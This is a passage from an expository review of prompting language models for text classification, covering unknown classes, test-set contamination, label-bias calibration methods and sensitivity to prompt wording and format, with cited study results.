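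About 11% of the incidents in the full test set are "Unknown", and Confli-mBERT correctly labels 57% of them. If the smaller sample has the same mix, these incidents account for about six of the ten percentage points by which Confli-mBERT beats Gemini 3 Flash in accuracy.

Customer messages present a similar problem, because some fit none of the categories a company has planned for. Grote, Hariharan and Weinhardt, in *Prompting for the Unknown*, simulated this with three datasets of 64 to 150 intents. They hid some intents from four models of 8 to 70 billion parameters and told the models to answer "unknown" if unsure. The majority vote of the four models was right for 93% of messages with a known intent but only 42% of those with a hidden one. Conventional classifiers trained on five examples per intent were right for 86% and 38%, so this weakness isn't unique to prompting. Asking directly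 whether a message was an outlier caught more hidden intents but also raised more false alarms.

More classes usually make a task harder. The four real topic datasets in Aarab's collection show the pattern clearly:

| Dataset | Classes | Best prompted model's macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 0.85 |
| Yahoo Answers topics | 10 | 0.59 |
| US State of the Union speeches | 21 | 0.55 |
| Party manifestos | 56 | 0.18 |

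When there are many classes, some will be similar, and each rare class that a model misses lowers its macro F1. But tasks with fewer classes aren't always easier. The best score for classifying social media posts by six emotions was 0.44, lower than for classifying the speeches by 21 policy areas. No prompted model scored above 0.47 at judging whether a summary is faithful to its article, though there are only two possible answers. Qwen3-8B apparently gave every summary the same label.

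A long list of labels can also be manageable if the prompt narrows it. Grote and colleagues put the five labelled messages most similar to the new one into each prompt, so the model had at most five known intents to choose from. This probably helps explain why their models did so well on known intents while Aarab's struggled with the 77 kinds of bank message, although Grote and colleagues also used larger models and asked them to reason first.

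The difficulty with emotions is instead that people disagree about them. The six labels for the social media posts are anger, fear, joy, love, sadness and surprise. A post about a newborn niece could reasonably be labelled "joy" or "love", but the answer key accepts only one. If two careful annotators agreed on 80% of the posts, a model that perfectly reproduced one annotator's labels would score 80% against the other's, and readers could not tell from the score that its errors were matters of opinion.

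Researchers can measure agreement between annotators before they test any model. One measure, Krippendorff's alpha, equals 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues report values close to or above 0.667, a common threshold for reliable annotation, for all their test sets. Labels at that level are usable but still contain a fair amount of disagreement, so a model's accuracy is easier to interpret when annotator agreement is reported with it.

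### Test-set contamination

All these scores are reliable only if the test texts are new to the model. Under contamination, some of those texts, perhaps with their labels, were in its training data. The model can then recall an answer instead of working it out, so its score overstates how well it would do on new texts. SST-2 and AG News have been public for more than a decade, long enough for copies to spread across the web.

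In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2023) tested whether models had seen task examples in training. They compared how GPT-3 models and several open models did on datasets released before and after each model's training data was collected. After allowing for differences in difficulty, they found that the models did surprisingly well on the older datasets. They found further evidence of contamination by inspecting training data and getting models to reproduce task examples. On classification tasks where contamination was impossible, the models rarely did significantly better than a program that always gives the most common label.

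That last result covers only models from 2023 and earlier, and a small test set can prevent a real advantage from reaching statistical significance. It therefore doesn't show that prompted classification is nearly worthless in general. The South Slavic comparison gives more reason for optimism about newer models. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues released their genre and topic test sets only on request, to keep them out of training data, and GPT-4o and GPT-5 still achieved some of the best scores.

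The sentiment test sets in that comparison, however, are public. Prompted models did best relative to the fine-tuned classifier on sentiment, so contamination may have helped them there. Contamination can't explain their poor results on political violence, since any exposure to the Global Terrorism Database during training should have improved those results.

Contamination is especially hard to prove for commercial models, whose makers don't publish the training data. *Information-Guided Identification* illustrates the difficulty.

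*Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) notes that testing a detection method requires models with known contamination, and that there is little firm evidence of contamination for commercial models. Its own probes found almost no sign of contamination for CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, and slight signs that a 2023 version of GPT-4 had been trained on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

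A model that had memorised the AG News test labels should score close to 100%, but the best prompted model in Aarab's comparison scored 85%, and GPT-4o scored 88% in Valdes Gonzalez's tests. These models are therefore unlikely to have memorised the labels wholesale, although partial contamination could still have added a few points. High scores on film reviews are harder to interpret, because a model that gets 95% right may have memorised labels or may simply be good at an easy task. Aarab avoided models with documented training on the test datasets but couldn't rule out undocumented overlap. Testing models on a few hundred newly written, hand-labelled reviews would give a cleaner estimate than another run on SST-2.

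## Label bias and its correction

Label bias is a model's tendency to favour some labels regardless of the input. Qwen3-8B showed an extreme form in Aarab's comparison, where it apparently gave every summary the same label. In milder cases the model still ranks good reviews above bad ones, but its threshold for one label is too low. Label calibration is meant to correct this bias by adjusting the label probabilities, usually without labelled data beyond the demonstrations.

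### Three biases in GPT-3

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters four demonstrations from SST-2 and varied their labels and order. Half of the test reviews were positive, so an unbiased model would have used each label about half the time. Instead, the model favoured whichever label was more common among the demonstrations, a tendency called majority-label bias. This bias also reduced average accuracy on DBPedia, a dataset of encyclopedia entries in 14 classes, from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one, because the model often repeated the demonstration's label.

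The model was also biased towards the label that came last. This recency bias can outweigh the majority label. After three positive demonstrations and then a negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of the reviews negative. Recency bias helps explain why reordering the same four demonstrations could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

Common-token bias, a preference for words that are frequent in the training text, can occur even when the prompt contains no demonstrations. DBPedia's classes are equally common, but GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the label words, the correlation between a word's frequency on the web and how often GPT-3 predicted it was 0.67, which is only moderate and based on just 14 words.

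According to Zhao and colleagues, the three biases together usually just shift the label probabilities. With one SST-2 prompt, the usual 50% threshold produced many false positives, but a threshold of 68% would have given 94% accuracy. The model had ranked the reviews well, and only the threshold was wrong. Finding the best threshold requires labelled reviews, so Zhao and colleagues looked for a way to estimate it without them.

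### Contextual calibration

Let C be the fixed part of the prompt (the instruction and any demonstrations) and x the text to classify. Suppose that each label's probability is proportional to a standing preference b(y) times the support e(y, x) that the text gives the label:

P(y | x, C) ∝ b(y) · e(y, x)

A text without content should support all labels equally, so its label probabilities reveal b(y). Zhao and colleagues put "N/A" in the place of the text and divided by the result, an operation they call contextual calibration:

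Q(y | x) = [P(y | x, C) / P(y | N/A, C)] / Σ_k [P(k | x, C) / P(k | N/A, C)]

Dividing by the sum over all labels k makes the corrected values add up to 1. If "N/A" gets 0.7 positive and 0.3 negative, and a review gets 0.6 and 0.4, the ratios are 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33, which rescale to 0.39 and 0.61. The label flips to negative because the review's positive probability is lower than that of "N/A". With two labels, the method moves the threshold for a positive label from 0.5 to the positive probability of "N/A", which is 0.7 here.

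The division has the same form as Holtzman and colleagues' correction for competing wordings. Zhao and colleagues averaged the label probabilities over the inputs "N/A", an empty string and a marker for a masked word. The table shows average accuracy in %.

| GPT-3 parameters | Demonstrations | SST-2, raw | SST-2, corrected | AG News, raw | AG News, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 0 | 57.2 | 71.4 | 44.7 | 63.2 |
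| 2.7 billion | 4 | 59.1 | 79.9 | 43.3 | 71.1 |
| 175 billion | 0 | 71.6 | 75.8 | 43.9 | 73.9 |
| 175 billion | 4 | 93.6 | 94.3 | 61.0 | 85.9 |

These are large gains for a few extra runs per prompt, except where the model was already doing well. But they depend on "N/A" being neutral, and often it isn't. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) found in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* that the correction made GPT-J favour "positive" on sentiment tasks. Presumably "N/A" sounds slightly negative, so the division overcompensates.

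Contextual calibration causes larger errors on tasks with two input texts, such as QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. When both texts are replaced with "N/A", they match, and the model leans towards "yes" for that reason alone. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that contextual calibration lowered the QNLI accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a Google model from 2023, from 81.2% to 56.9%.

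The method can also fail when labels have several tokens. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, tried it on eight such datasets with Llama 3.1 8B and five demonstrations, and average macro F1 fell from 54.2 to 15.4. This happens because the correction compounds with each token. If a real text makes every token of a label twice as likely as "N/A" does, a one-token label gains a factor of 2 and a five-token label a factor of 2^5 = 32, so the method picks long labels regardless of the text. Taking the geometric mean of each label's token probabilities before dividing reduces both gains to 2. This change raised average F1 to 63.5, but on AG News the method still lowered F1 from 83.8 to 78.0.

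### Domain-label bias

Some label words fit the subject of a dataset better than others. Medical notes mostly concern people with health problems, so their vocabulary may push a model towards "sick" even when a particular note describes a healthy patient. Fei and colleagues call this domain-label bias. They demonstrated it with tweets labelled "hate" or "neutral". GPT-J favoured neither label when given random English words, but when given random words from the tweets, it assigned a probability of 0.95 to "hate" and 0.05 to "neutral".

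"N/A" can't reveal this bias because it contains none of the vocabulary. Domain-context calibration therefore replaces it with random words from the task's own unlabelled texts. The program draws as many words as an average text has, records the label probabilities, repeats this M = 20 times and averages:

P̄(y | C) = (1/M) Σ_j P(y | random text j, C)

ŷ = argmax_{y ∈ L} P(y | x, C) / P̄(y | C)

Fei and colleagues tested GPT-J on 24 datasets and GPT-3 on a subset of them. With eight demonstrations, the method raised average macro F1 by 20% for GPT-J and 18% for GPT-3. The gains were largest where domain-label bias was strong. The next table gives the average macro F1 on three tweet datasets (hate, irony and offensive language) that Fei and colleagues picked because the datasets had strong bias.

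| Model | Demonstrations | Uncorrected | Contextual | Domain-context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 0 | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-J | 8 | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-3 | 0 | 51.5 | 36.2 | 61.4 |
| GPT-3 | 8 | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |

Contextual calibration greatly reduced performance on these tasks when the prompt contained no demonstrations. Fei and colleagues found that larger versions of GPT-3 did better than smaller ones on these tasks only with the domain-context correction.

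Domain-context calibration assumes that random words from the texts keep their subject but carry no evidence for either label. This is doubtful if the classes are very unequal. If 90% of the posts on a forum are hateful, a random handful of their words is good evidence of hate, and dividing by the model's prediction for those words discards that evidence. Random words also work badly in place of a question and its answer. On QNLI, the method lowered PaLM 2-S's score from 81.2% to 65.6%.

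### Batch calibration

Zhou and colleagues dropped the artificial inputs and estimated the bias from the real ones. Their batch calibration averages each label's log probability over M unlabelled texts and subtracts the average:

ŷ = argmax_{y ∈ L} [log P(y | x, C) − (1/M) Σ_i log P(y | x_i, C)]

This takes no extra runs, because the program has to classify those texts anyway. About ten texts were enough for a good estimate, and the program can update the average as more arrive. With two labels, the method again moves a threshold. It labels a text positive if its log-odds, the logarithm of P(positive)/P(negative), are above the batch's average.

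Batch calibration subtracts the batch's average log-odds from each prediction, which is a mistake when most of the batch really is positive. Suppose an unbiased model classifies 100 reviews. It assigns log-odds of +3 (a 95% probability of being positive) to 50 enthusiastic reviews, +1 (73%) to 40 lukewarm but positive ones, and −3 (5%) to 10 negative ones. All 100 labels are correct. The average is +1.6, so batch calibration relabels the 40 lukewarm reviews as negative and accuracy drops to 60%.

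Zhou and colleagues compared the three corrections on 13 tasks, with one demonstration per class. The table gives average accuracy in %.

| Correction | PaLM 2-S | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 75.2 |
| Contextual | 62.4 | 77.8 |
| Domain-context | 65.0 | 76.9 |
| Batch | 74.4 | 81.1 |

Twelve of the 13 tasks involve more than one text, and artificial inputs do worst on such tasks. On SST-2, the only single-text task, the methods hardly differed. PaLM 2-S scored 93.6% without correction and between 94.3% and 95.5% with the three corrections.

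Batch calibration also lowered some scores. PaLM 2-L's score fell from 73.2% to 70.4% on MRPC, where about two thirds of the sentence pairs are paraphrases. Without demonstrations in the prompt, PaLM 2-S's score fell from 85.7% to 67.9% on CB, a test set of only 56 items with one rare class. Unequal class sizes are a plausible reason, but they don't always cause a loss. With demonstrations, batch calibration raised PaLM 2-S's score on CB from 45.7% to 78.2%.

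If some labelled texts are available, a user can multiply the subtracted average by a strength γ and choose the γ that works best on them. A γ of 0 applies no correction, and a γ of 1 applies it in full. Choosing γ with 128 labelled texts per class raised PaLM 2-S's average accuracy by one more point.

### What remains after instruction tuning and calibration

Accuracy can improve while a good deal of bias remains, so Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, measured the bias directly. They tested ten models on 279 tasks: base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon, with 7 to 40 billion parameters. One of their two measures compares the accuracy on each class, acc_y, with the overall accuracy, acc:

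RSD = √[(1/|L|) Σ_y (acc_y − acc)²] / acc

A relative standard deviation (RSD) of 0 means that the model does equally well on every class. For example, a model that gets all 90 positive reviews right but only 2 of 10 negative ones has an RSD of 0.56.

Their other measure, BiasScore, averages each label's probability with the true classes weighted equally, then takes half the sum of the absolute differences between these averages and 1/|L|. The two measures can differ sharply. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 for every input in a balanced yes/no test, its BiasScore is only 0.05, but its RSD is 1 because it never answers "no".

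With at most two demonstrations, every Llama 2 model had an RSD of at least 0.6, and the base models had an RSD of around 0.9. Eight demonstrations lowered RSD to about 0.4, and more demonstrations hardly reduced it further. Instruction tuning lowered RSD but often raised BiasScore, so the tuned models were right on more classes while their probabilities were more skewed towards some labels.

Contextual calibration improved accuracy little or not at all, and it made the bias of instruction-tuned models substantially worse. Domain-context calibration helped when prompts had few or no demonstrations, but it mostly failed on instruction-tuned models given eight or more. Reif and Schwartz suspect that the placeholders and random words used for calibration are too unlike the well-formed inputs these models were tuned on.

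They therefore estimated the bias from the demonstrations themselves. They removed one demonstration from the prompt, had the model label its text, and repeated this for each of the others. They averaged the probabilities within each true label, then across labels, so that an unequal mix of demonstrations wouldn't distort the estimate the way an unbalanced batch would. With 8 or 16 demonstrations, this beat both older corrections by a wide margin on accuracy and bias, though the RSD remained considerable.

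Majority-label bias was weaker than in GPT-3. On 197 two-label tasks with eight demonstrations, the mix of labels mattered little unless at least seven demonstrations had the same label. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) also found less majority-label bias on SST-2 in larger and instruction-tuned models. But *BiasICL* (2025) still found the bias in models that read both text and images. When these models classified medical images, the share of positive answers rose almost in proportion to the share of positive demonstrations.

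### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recency bias can be reversed. In *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters tended not to predict the labels of the most recent demonstrations. A user therefore can't infer the direction of the bias from the order of the demonstrations.

Tan and colleagues focused mainly on prompts that contain different demonstrations for each text. The bias changes from text to text, and estimating it separately each time multiplies the number of runs. Their method records the negative log-probability of each demonstration's label, −log P(y_j | x_j, earlier demonstrations), and a small network turns these values into a correction. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points for the smaller model and 3.5 for the larger one, averaged over eight datasets. However, training the network requires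 labelled examples, which removes part of the appeal of calibration.

*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) studied models that give nearly every text the same label. It tested five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on balanced data with 20 pairs of label words, including arbitrary ones such as "circle" and "square". With eight demonstrations that alternated between the labels, 45 of 86 combinations of model and word pair collapsed. Contextual and domain-context calibration each repaired 16 of them. Batch calibration restored the balance in all 45 and good accuracy in 36. Accuracy is more informative than balance here, because batch calibration subtracts the average score, which usually puts a fair share of the texts on each side of the threshold, and the test sets had exactly the equal classes that the method assumes.

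The results are also evidence against the simple explanation that models favour the more common label word. When one label word was at least 2.5 times as frequent as the other, the models collapsed towards the more frequent word in only 7 of 14 cases. Their preference before any demonstrations predicted the direction of collapse better, matching it in 33 of 45 cases.

The collapse may depend heavily on the prompt's details. Even with the ordinary labels "positive" and "negative", Llama-3-8B-Instruct labelled 91% of the SST-2 sentences positive and was right only about half the time. This is surprisingly poor, since Qwen3-4B, given no demonstrations, scored 0.87 on similar snippets in Aarab's comparison. Guo and Yuan also report that an earlier template with a space after the final "Answer:" produced biases in a different direction.

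Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriCalRAG*, tested two of the corrections on the practical task of deciding whether a five-line excerpt from a computer log shows an anomaly. They used Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-Small-22B on four datasets, with anomalies in half the excerpts in each. They called a result degenerate if the model labelled fewer than 15% or more than 85% of the excerpts anomalous. The table gives the number of degenerate results.

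| Prompt | Uncorrected | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Two fixed demonstrations | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Three similar demonstrations for each excerpt | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Total | 11 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

Neither contextual calibration nor batch calibration helped much, and contextual calibration unbalanced two results that had been fine. Batch calibration's failure is odd because it worked for Guo and Yuan. It can fail when a few extreme scores pull the average it subtracts away from the rest. If 95 excerpts have log-odds of 0.1 and five have −10, the average is about −0.4, and the corrected model still calls 95% of them anomalous. It is hard to recommend any of these corrections as a default because their results are mixed. A user who wants one should first test it on labelled texts from the same task.

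### When a service returns no probabilities

All of these methods need a probability for every label, so the published versions don't work with a service that returns only text or leaves out the less probable labels. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note the same limitation for labels that a model generates freely.

Counting the labels over repeated runs is a poor substitute here. If all ten runs return "positive", the estimate for "negative" is zero, and dividing it by any nonzero number leaves it at zero.

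Detecting the bias is easier than correcting it. Patel and colleagues counted how often a model gave each label, which also works for commercial models. Without demonstrations, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) labeled 92% of the excerpts in one dataset and 11% in another as anomalous, though the true share was 50% in both. Across all four datasets the share was 52%, which looks balanced, so labels have to be counted separately for each kind of text. A user who doesn't know the true share can label a sample by hand and compute the accuracy for each class. These accuracies are the only figures needed to calculate RSD.

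## How wording and format change the answers

In Guo and Yuan's tests, a single space at the end of the prompt changed the direction of label bias. Such small details can also change accuracy, sometimes greatly. Most of the largest changes were found in open models from 2023 and 2024, often using prompts with no task instruction. Instruction-tuned models given a clear instruction are much steadier on average, though their answers to individual texts still change with the wording.

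### Colons, spaces and capitals

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, tested how prompt format affects accuracy on 53 tasks, 34 of them classification and 19 multiple choice. They kept each task's instruction and demonstrations fixed and varied only the capitalization of the headings, the punctuation after them, the spacing and the numbering of options. For each task they drew ten formats at random and computed the spread, which is the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst.

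The median spread between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, for Llama 2 13B, a Meta model from 2023. A larger search covered 320 formats with one demonstration. Its median spread was 17.1 points for Llama 2 70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5, whose spread reached 56 points on its worst task. The two searches aren't directly comparable, because adding formats can't narrow a spread and may widen it.

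Some of the most striking changes are below. Each row is a different task.

| Change to the format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| Add a space after "Passage::" and "Answer::" | 7.6% | 63.8% |
| Remove the space after "input::" and "output::" | 41.8% | 61.6% |
| Change "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case | 61.4% | 71.4% |
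| Change "Passage" and "Answer" to capitals | 37.2% | 44.1% |

An extra space or capital letters can help on one task and hurt on another, so it is hard to find a general rule. The 4.3% in the first row is odd because random guessing among the task's four possible answers would score 25%. The model probably gave nearly every passage the same label, which was rarely correct, so this looks like label bias caused by the format.

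Most small changes do far less. When Sclar and colleagues compared label probabilities, 11% of single changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points. When they looked for the answer at the start of the generated text, 24% did. When they made two changes in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, which is what chance predicts, so improving a prompt one small change at a time is unlikely to work well.

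A format that works well for one model may work badly for another. In *Mind Your Format*, Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024) tested 21 models of up to 70 billion parameters on SST-2, AG News, DBPedia and TREC, a set of questions sorted by the kind of answer they ask for. They ranked 30 formats for each of 19 base models and compared the top ten between every pair of models. Only a few pairs shared seven or more formats, even within one model family. Two sets of ten chosen at random would typically share three or four.

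One way to reduce the effect of format is to run the same text through several formats and average the label probabilities. With two demonstrations from SST-2, Llama 2 70B averaged 83% with a single format, with a standard deviation of 14 points between runs. Averaging over five formats raised the score to 95% and cut the standard deviation to 1 point, but the model had to process each text five times instead of once.

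### Measuring prompt sensitivity

The spread is easy to understand, but it needs an answer key, and it misses changes that cancel out. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, therefore proposed two measures that start from the individual text. Let p(y | x) be the share of prompts that give text x the label y, and |L| the number of labels. The sensitivity for that text is

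S(x) = −Σ_y p(y | x) ln p(y | x) / ln |L|

A text scores 0 if the model gives it the same label under every prompt, and 1 if the labels it gets are spread evenly across all the options. The model's sensitivity is the average score over the texts, and calculating it doesn't require an answer key.

Consistency compares two texts x and x′ that have the same correct label:

K(x, x′) = 1 − ½ Σ_y |p(y | x) − p(y | x′)|

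The consistency of a class is the average over all pairs of its texts, including each text paired with itself. When consistency is low, rewording the prompt affects some texts in the class differently from others, so a single change to the prompt may not fix them all.

Here are three prompts and five film reviews:

| Review | Correct label | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
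| 1 | positive | positive | positive | positive | 0 |
| 2 | positive | positive | positive | negative | 0.92 |
| 3 | positive | positive | negative | negative | 0.92 |
| 4 | negative | negative | negative | negative | 0 |
| 5 | negative | negative | negative | positive | 0.92 |
| Accuracy or mean | | 100% | 80% | 40% | 0.55 |

The spread is 60 points and the sensitivity is 0.55. Among the positive reviews, pairs 1–2 and 2–3 each have a consistency of 0.67, and pair 1–3 has 0.33. The average consistency is 0.70 for the positive class and 0.83 for the negative class, but these averages include each review paired with itself, which always scores 1. These self-pairs raise the average more in smaller classes. Without them, the averages would be 0.56 for the positive class and 0.67 for the negative class.

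Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2025), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, borrow Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement between human annotators, and treat each prompt as an annotator. Their Prompt Stability Score is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. In the example, two prompts picked at random disagree about a review 40% of the time, and two labels picked at random from all fifteen differ 53% of the time. The score is 1 − 0.40/0.53 = 0.25, far below the 0.8 under which Barrie and colleagues advise a researcher to look for the cause.

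They computed the score for twelve tasks with political texts, news and survey answers, mostly using GPT-3.5. Repeating the same prompt 30 times usually gave a score above 0.8. When a program paraphrased the prompt more and more freely, the scores fell, for some tasks even when the paraphrases were close to the original. Some of the freer paraphrases were garbled, so low scores there may only reflect bad prompts.

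One of the least stable tasks was guessing whether an American had voted for Biden or Trump from a profile that left out party and ideology. A newer GPT-4o model was more stable on the other problem tasks but not on this one. The profile often doesn't contain enough information to determine the vote, and rewording the question doesn't add any.

None of these measures shows whether the answers are right. When Errica and colleagues had Llama 3 70B sort scientific papers into seven fields, its sensitivity was only 0.04, but it classified just 63% of the papers correctly.

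### Naming the task and the labels

Many prompts in this research don't state what the model should do. Pecher and colleagues tested how much this omission contributes to the sensitivity. They ran their ten minimal and ten instruction prompts on SST-2, AG News, ISEAR and four multiple-choice datasets. The ten models were base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 2 13B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B.

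The instruction prompts usually gave higher accuracy and less variation than the minimal prompts. The effect on variation was clearest in multiple choice, where the minimal prompts already listed the options. A proper instruction raised average accuracy there by only about 3 points but cut the spread from 20–30 points to 2–3.

AG News was the main exception. The minimal prompts did better on it with every model, and with Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 2 13B they sometimes did better on the other classification datasets too. Pecher and colleagues suspect that small or old models perform poorly with longer instructions, or that the models had been trained on the test data. One of the ten AG News instructions puts the heading "Topic:" before both the news text and the space for the answer, apparently by mistake. That can't explain much of the gap, since the other nine are fine.

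Instruction tuning raised accuracy by about 1 to 15 points with minimal prompts and 6 to 21 with instructions. Adding two demonstrations per class gave the most consistent improvement and, combined with instruction tuning, removed most of the remaining sensitivity. Label calibration did nearly as well in some cases but was 8 points behind the demonstrations for Llama 3.1 8B on AG News. Using calibration and demonstrations together added little, which suggests that they fix the same problem.

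Pecher and colleagues found that prompts tended to be more accurate when they gave the label words a higher average probability. The correlation was 0.757 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.532 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.337 for Llama 2 13B. A user without labelled texts could therefore discard prompts under which the labels are very improbable. With Llama 2, though, this would be little better than guessing, because a correlation of 0.337 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in accuracy.

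### Defining the classes

A prompt can also explain what each label means, but this does not always help. Errica and colleagues compared a plain list of classes with a list that described each one, using 30 rewordings of the task description. On CB, where the model judges whether a text supports a statement, the descriptions raised the score of Mixtral 8x7B (Mistral, 2023) from 0.67 to 0.79 and lowered its sensitivity from 0.20 to 0.01. On DBPedia, they lowered Llama 3 70B's score from 0.95 to 0.74 and raised its sensitivity from 0.02 to 0.06.

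Adding one targeted sentence may help more than adding a full set of definitions. When Errica and colleagues ranked the TREC questions by Llama 3's sensitivity to rewording, the top ten all asked for a date, such as "When did Hawaii become a state?" The answer key puts dates in the "Number" class, which isn't obvious from the name. After they added a sentence saying that questions about dates belong to that class, accuracy on these ten questions across all 30 rewordings rose from 51% to 86%. They wrote the sentence with these questions in view, so the gain on unseen date questions might be smaller. However, they didn't need labelled data to find the problem, because they could look at where the rewordings disagreed.

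Researchers who already have a codebook, the written rules for human annotators, can use it as the prompt. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) did this and found 82% to 88% agreement with the annotators. Those figures are less impressive if one class is much more common than the others. Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026) found that a little added context brings most of the gain, so a user probably doesn't need to start with the whole codebook.

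### Does the fault lie with the model or the test?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from poor scoring. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six question-answering benchmarks, using twelve versions of the prompts. They first scored the answers in the usual ways, by comparing option probabilities or extracting the answer with fixed rules. Then they had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each written answer matched the key.

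The difference was large for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model from 2024, on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. With option probabilities, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judge, probably a slip for 1.7, since twelve prompts with so small a deviation cannot have a range that wide.) The judge also made the ranking of the four open models steadier, raising the average correlation between rankings under different prompts from 0.30 to 0.92.

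This is further evidence against scoring instruction-tuned models by option probabilities. It is weaker evidence that a judge recovers correct answers that rigid rules miss, because on the multiple-choice benchmarks the judge scores a written reply while the other method uses option probabilities. On the mathematics benchmark, where the rules were good, the judge made almost no difference.

The human check in the same paper also found that considerable sensitivity to the prompt remains. Annotators marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve prompts. On 73% of the questions, the twelve answers were all right or all wrong. On the other 27%, at least one prompt changed the outcome, and this share was 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Average accuracy can still stay almost constant, since gains on some questions offset losses on others.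 Hua and colleagues are largely right where benchmark scores are concerned, but sensitivity is still a problem for someone who needs the label of a particular text.

The date questions are also evidence that scoring errors alone don't explain the differences. Adding a sentence about what "Number" means changed Llama 3's answers, and it would not have fixed a faulty answer parser.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still treats sensitivity as a property of models, and reports that instruction tuning raises average performance but does little to reduce sensitivity. Some of its evidence is old, including tests of the Llama 2 chat models. In those tests, the standard deviation between prompts rose slightly from the 7B to the 70B version, and the 70B version's best and worst prompts were 45 points apart. Pecher and colleagues, using mostly newer models, got a better result from instruction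 tuning, at least when they combined it with clear prompts and demonstrations.

A judge is also a prompted model, so its verdicts may depend on wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two judges choose the better of two responses to each of ten questions, using two equivalent prompts. GPT-4o mini chose the same response under both prompts on eight questions, and GPT-4.1 mini on seven. The test was tiny, and choosing the better response is harder than matching an answer to a key. When Hua and colleagues replaced their judge with GPT-4o mini, the scores hardly changed. Classification with a short list of labels rarely needs a judge, as long as the program reads the written answer sensibly.

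### Inside the model

A badly specified prompt could make a model process the text incorrectly, or the model could process it correctly but fail to output the label. To distinguish these cases, Pecher and colleagues trained a probe for each layer and prompt. A probe is a small classifier that predicts the correct label from the model's hidden state at that layer.

From the middle layers onwards, the probes did nearly as well with minimal prompts as with instructions on SST-2 and AG News. The hidden states contained the information needed for these tasks, so the failures probably arose when the model turned it into an answer. The probes did better with instructions on the seven emotions of ISEAR, and they scored about 10 points lower with minimal prompts on multiple choice. Vague prompts therefore seem to affect how the model processes harder tasks as well as what it outputs. However, a probe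 learns from labelled examples, so its success doesn't prove that the model uses the information. These probes could also pick up complicated patterns, and simple linear ones did worse than chance in the later layers.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, followed pairs of prompts with the same meaning through eleven models of up to 4 billion parameters, mostly on multiple-choice questions. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for the two prompts at some layer, and y the correct answer. If the states are close together, a first-order approximation gives

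|log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log P(y | h₀)‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The left side is the difference the wording makes to the answer. The first factor on the right is how strongly the answer responds to a small change in the hidden state, and the second is the distance between the two states. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The first factor shrank, but not enough to offset this growth, so the limit on the difference became looser from layer to layer.

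Liu and Chu conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart, whereas an image classifier they trained pulled pictures of the same class together. The comparison isn't quite fair because they scaled the image vectors to length 1, which caps the distance between any two at 2, but evidently didn't scale the language model's vectors. A distance of 70 may partly reflect hidden states that get longer in later layers. Also, a loose limit on a difference doesn't make the difference large.

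Their intervention is more informative. They replaced the hidden state of one prompt with that of the other and let the model continue. In Qwen1.5 4B, the average difference in log probability without the swap was 2.49, so one wording made the correct answer about 12 times as likely as the other. The difference fell to 1.66 with a swap a quarter of the way through the layers, 1.06 with a swap halfway through, and 0.73, or a factor of about 2, with a swap three quarters of the way through. Some reduction is expected because a later swap leaves fewer layers in which the prompts can diverge again. But the figures show that the effect of wording builds up over many layers.

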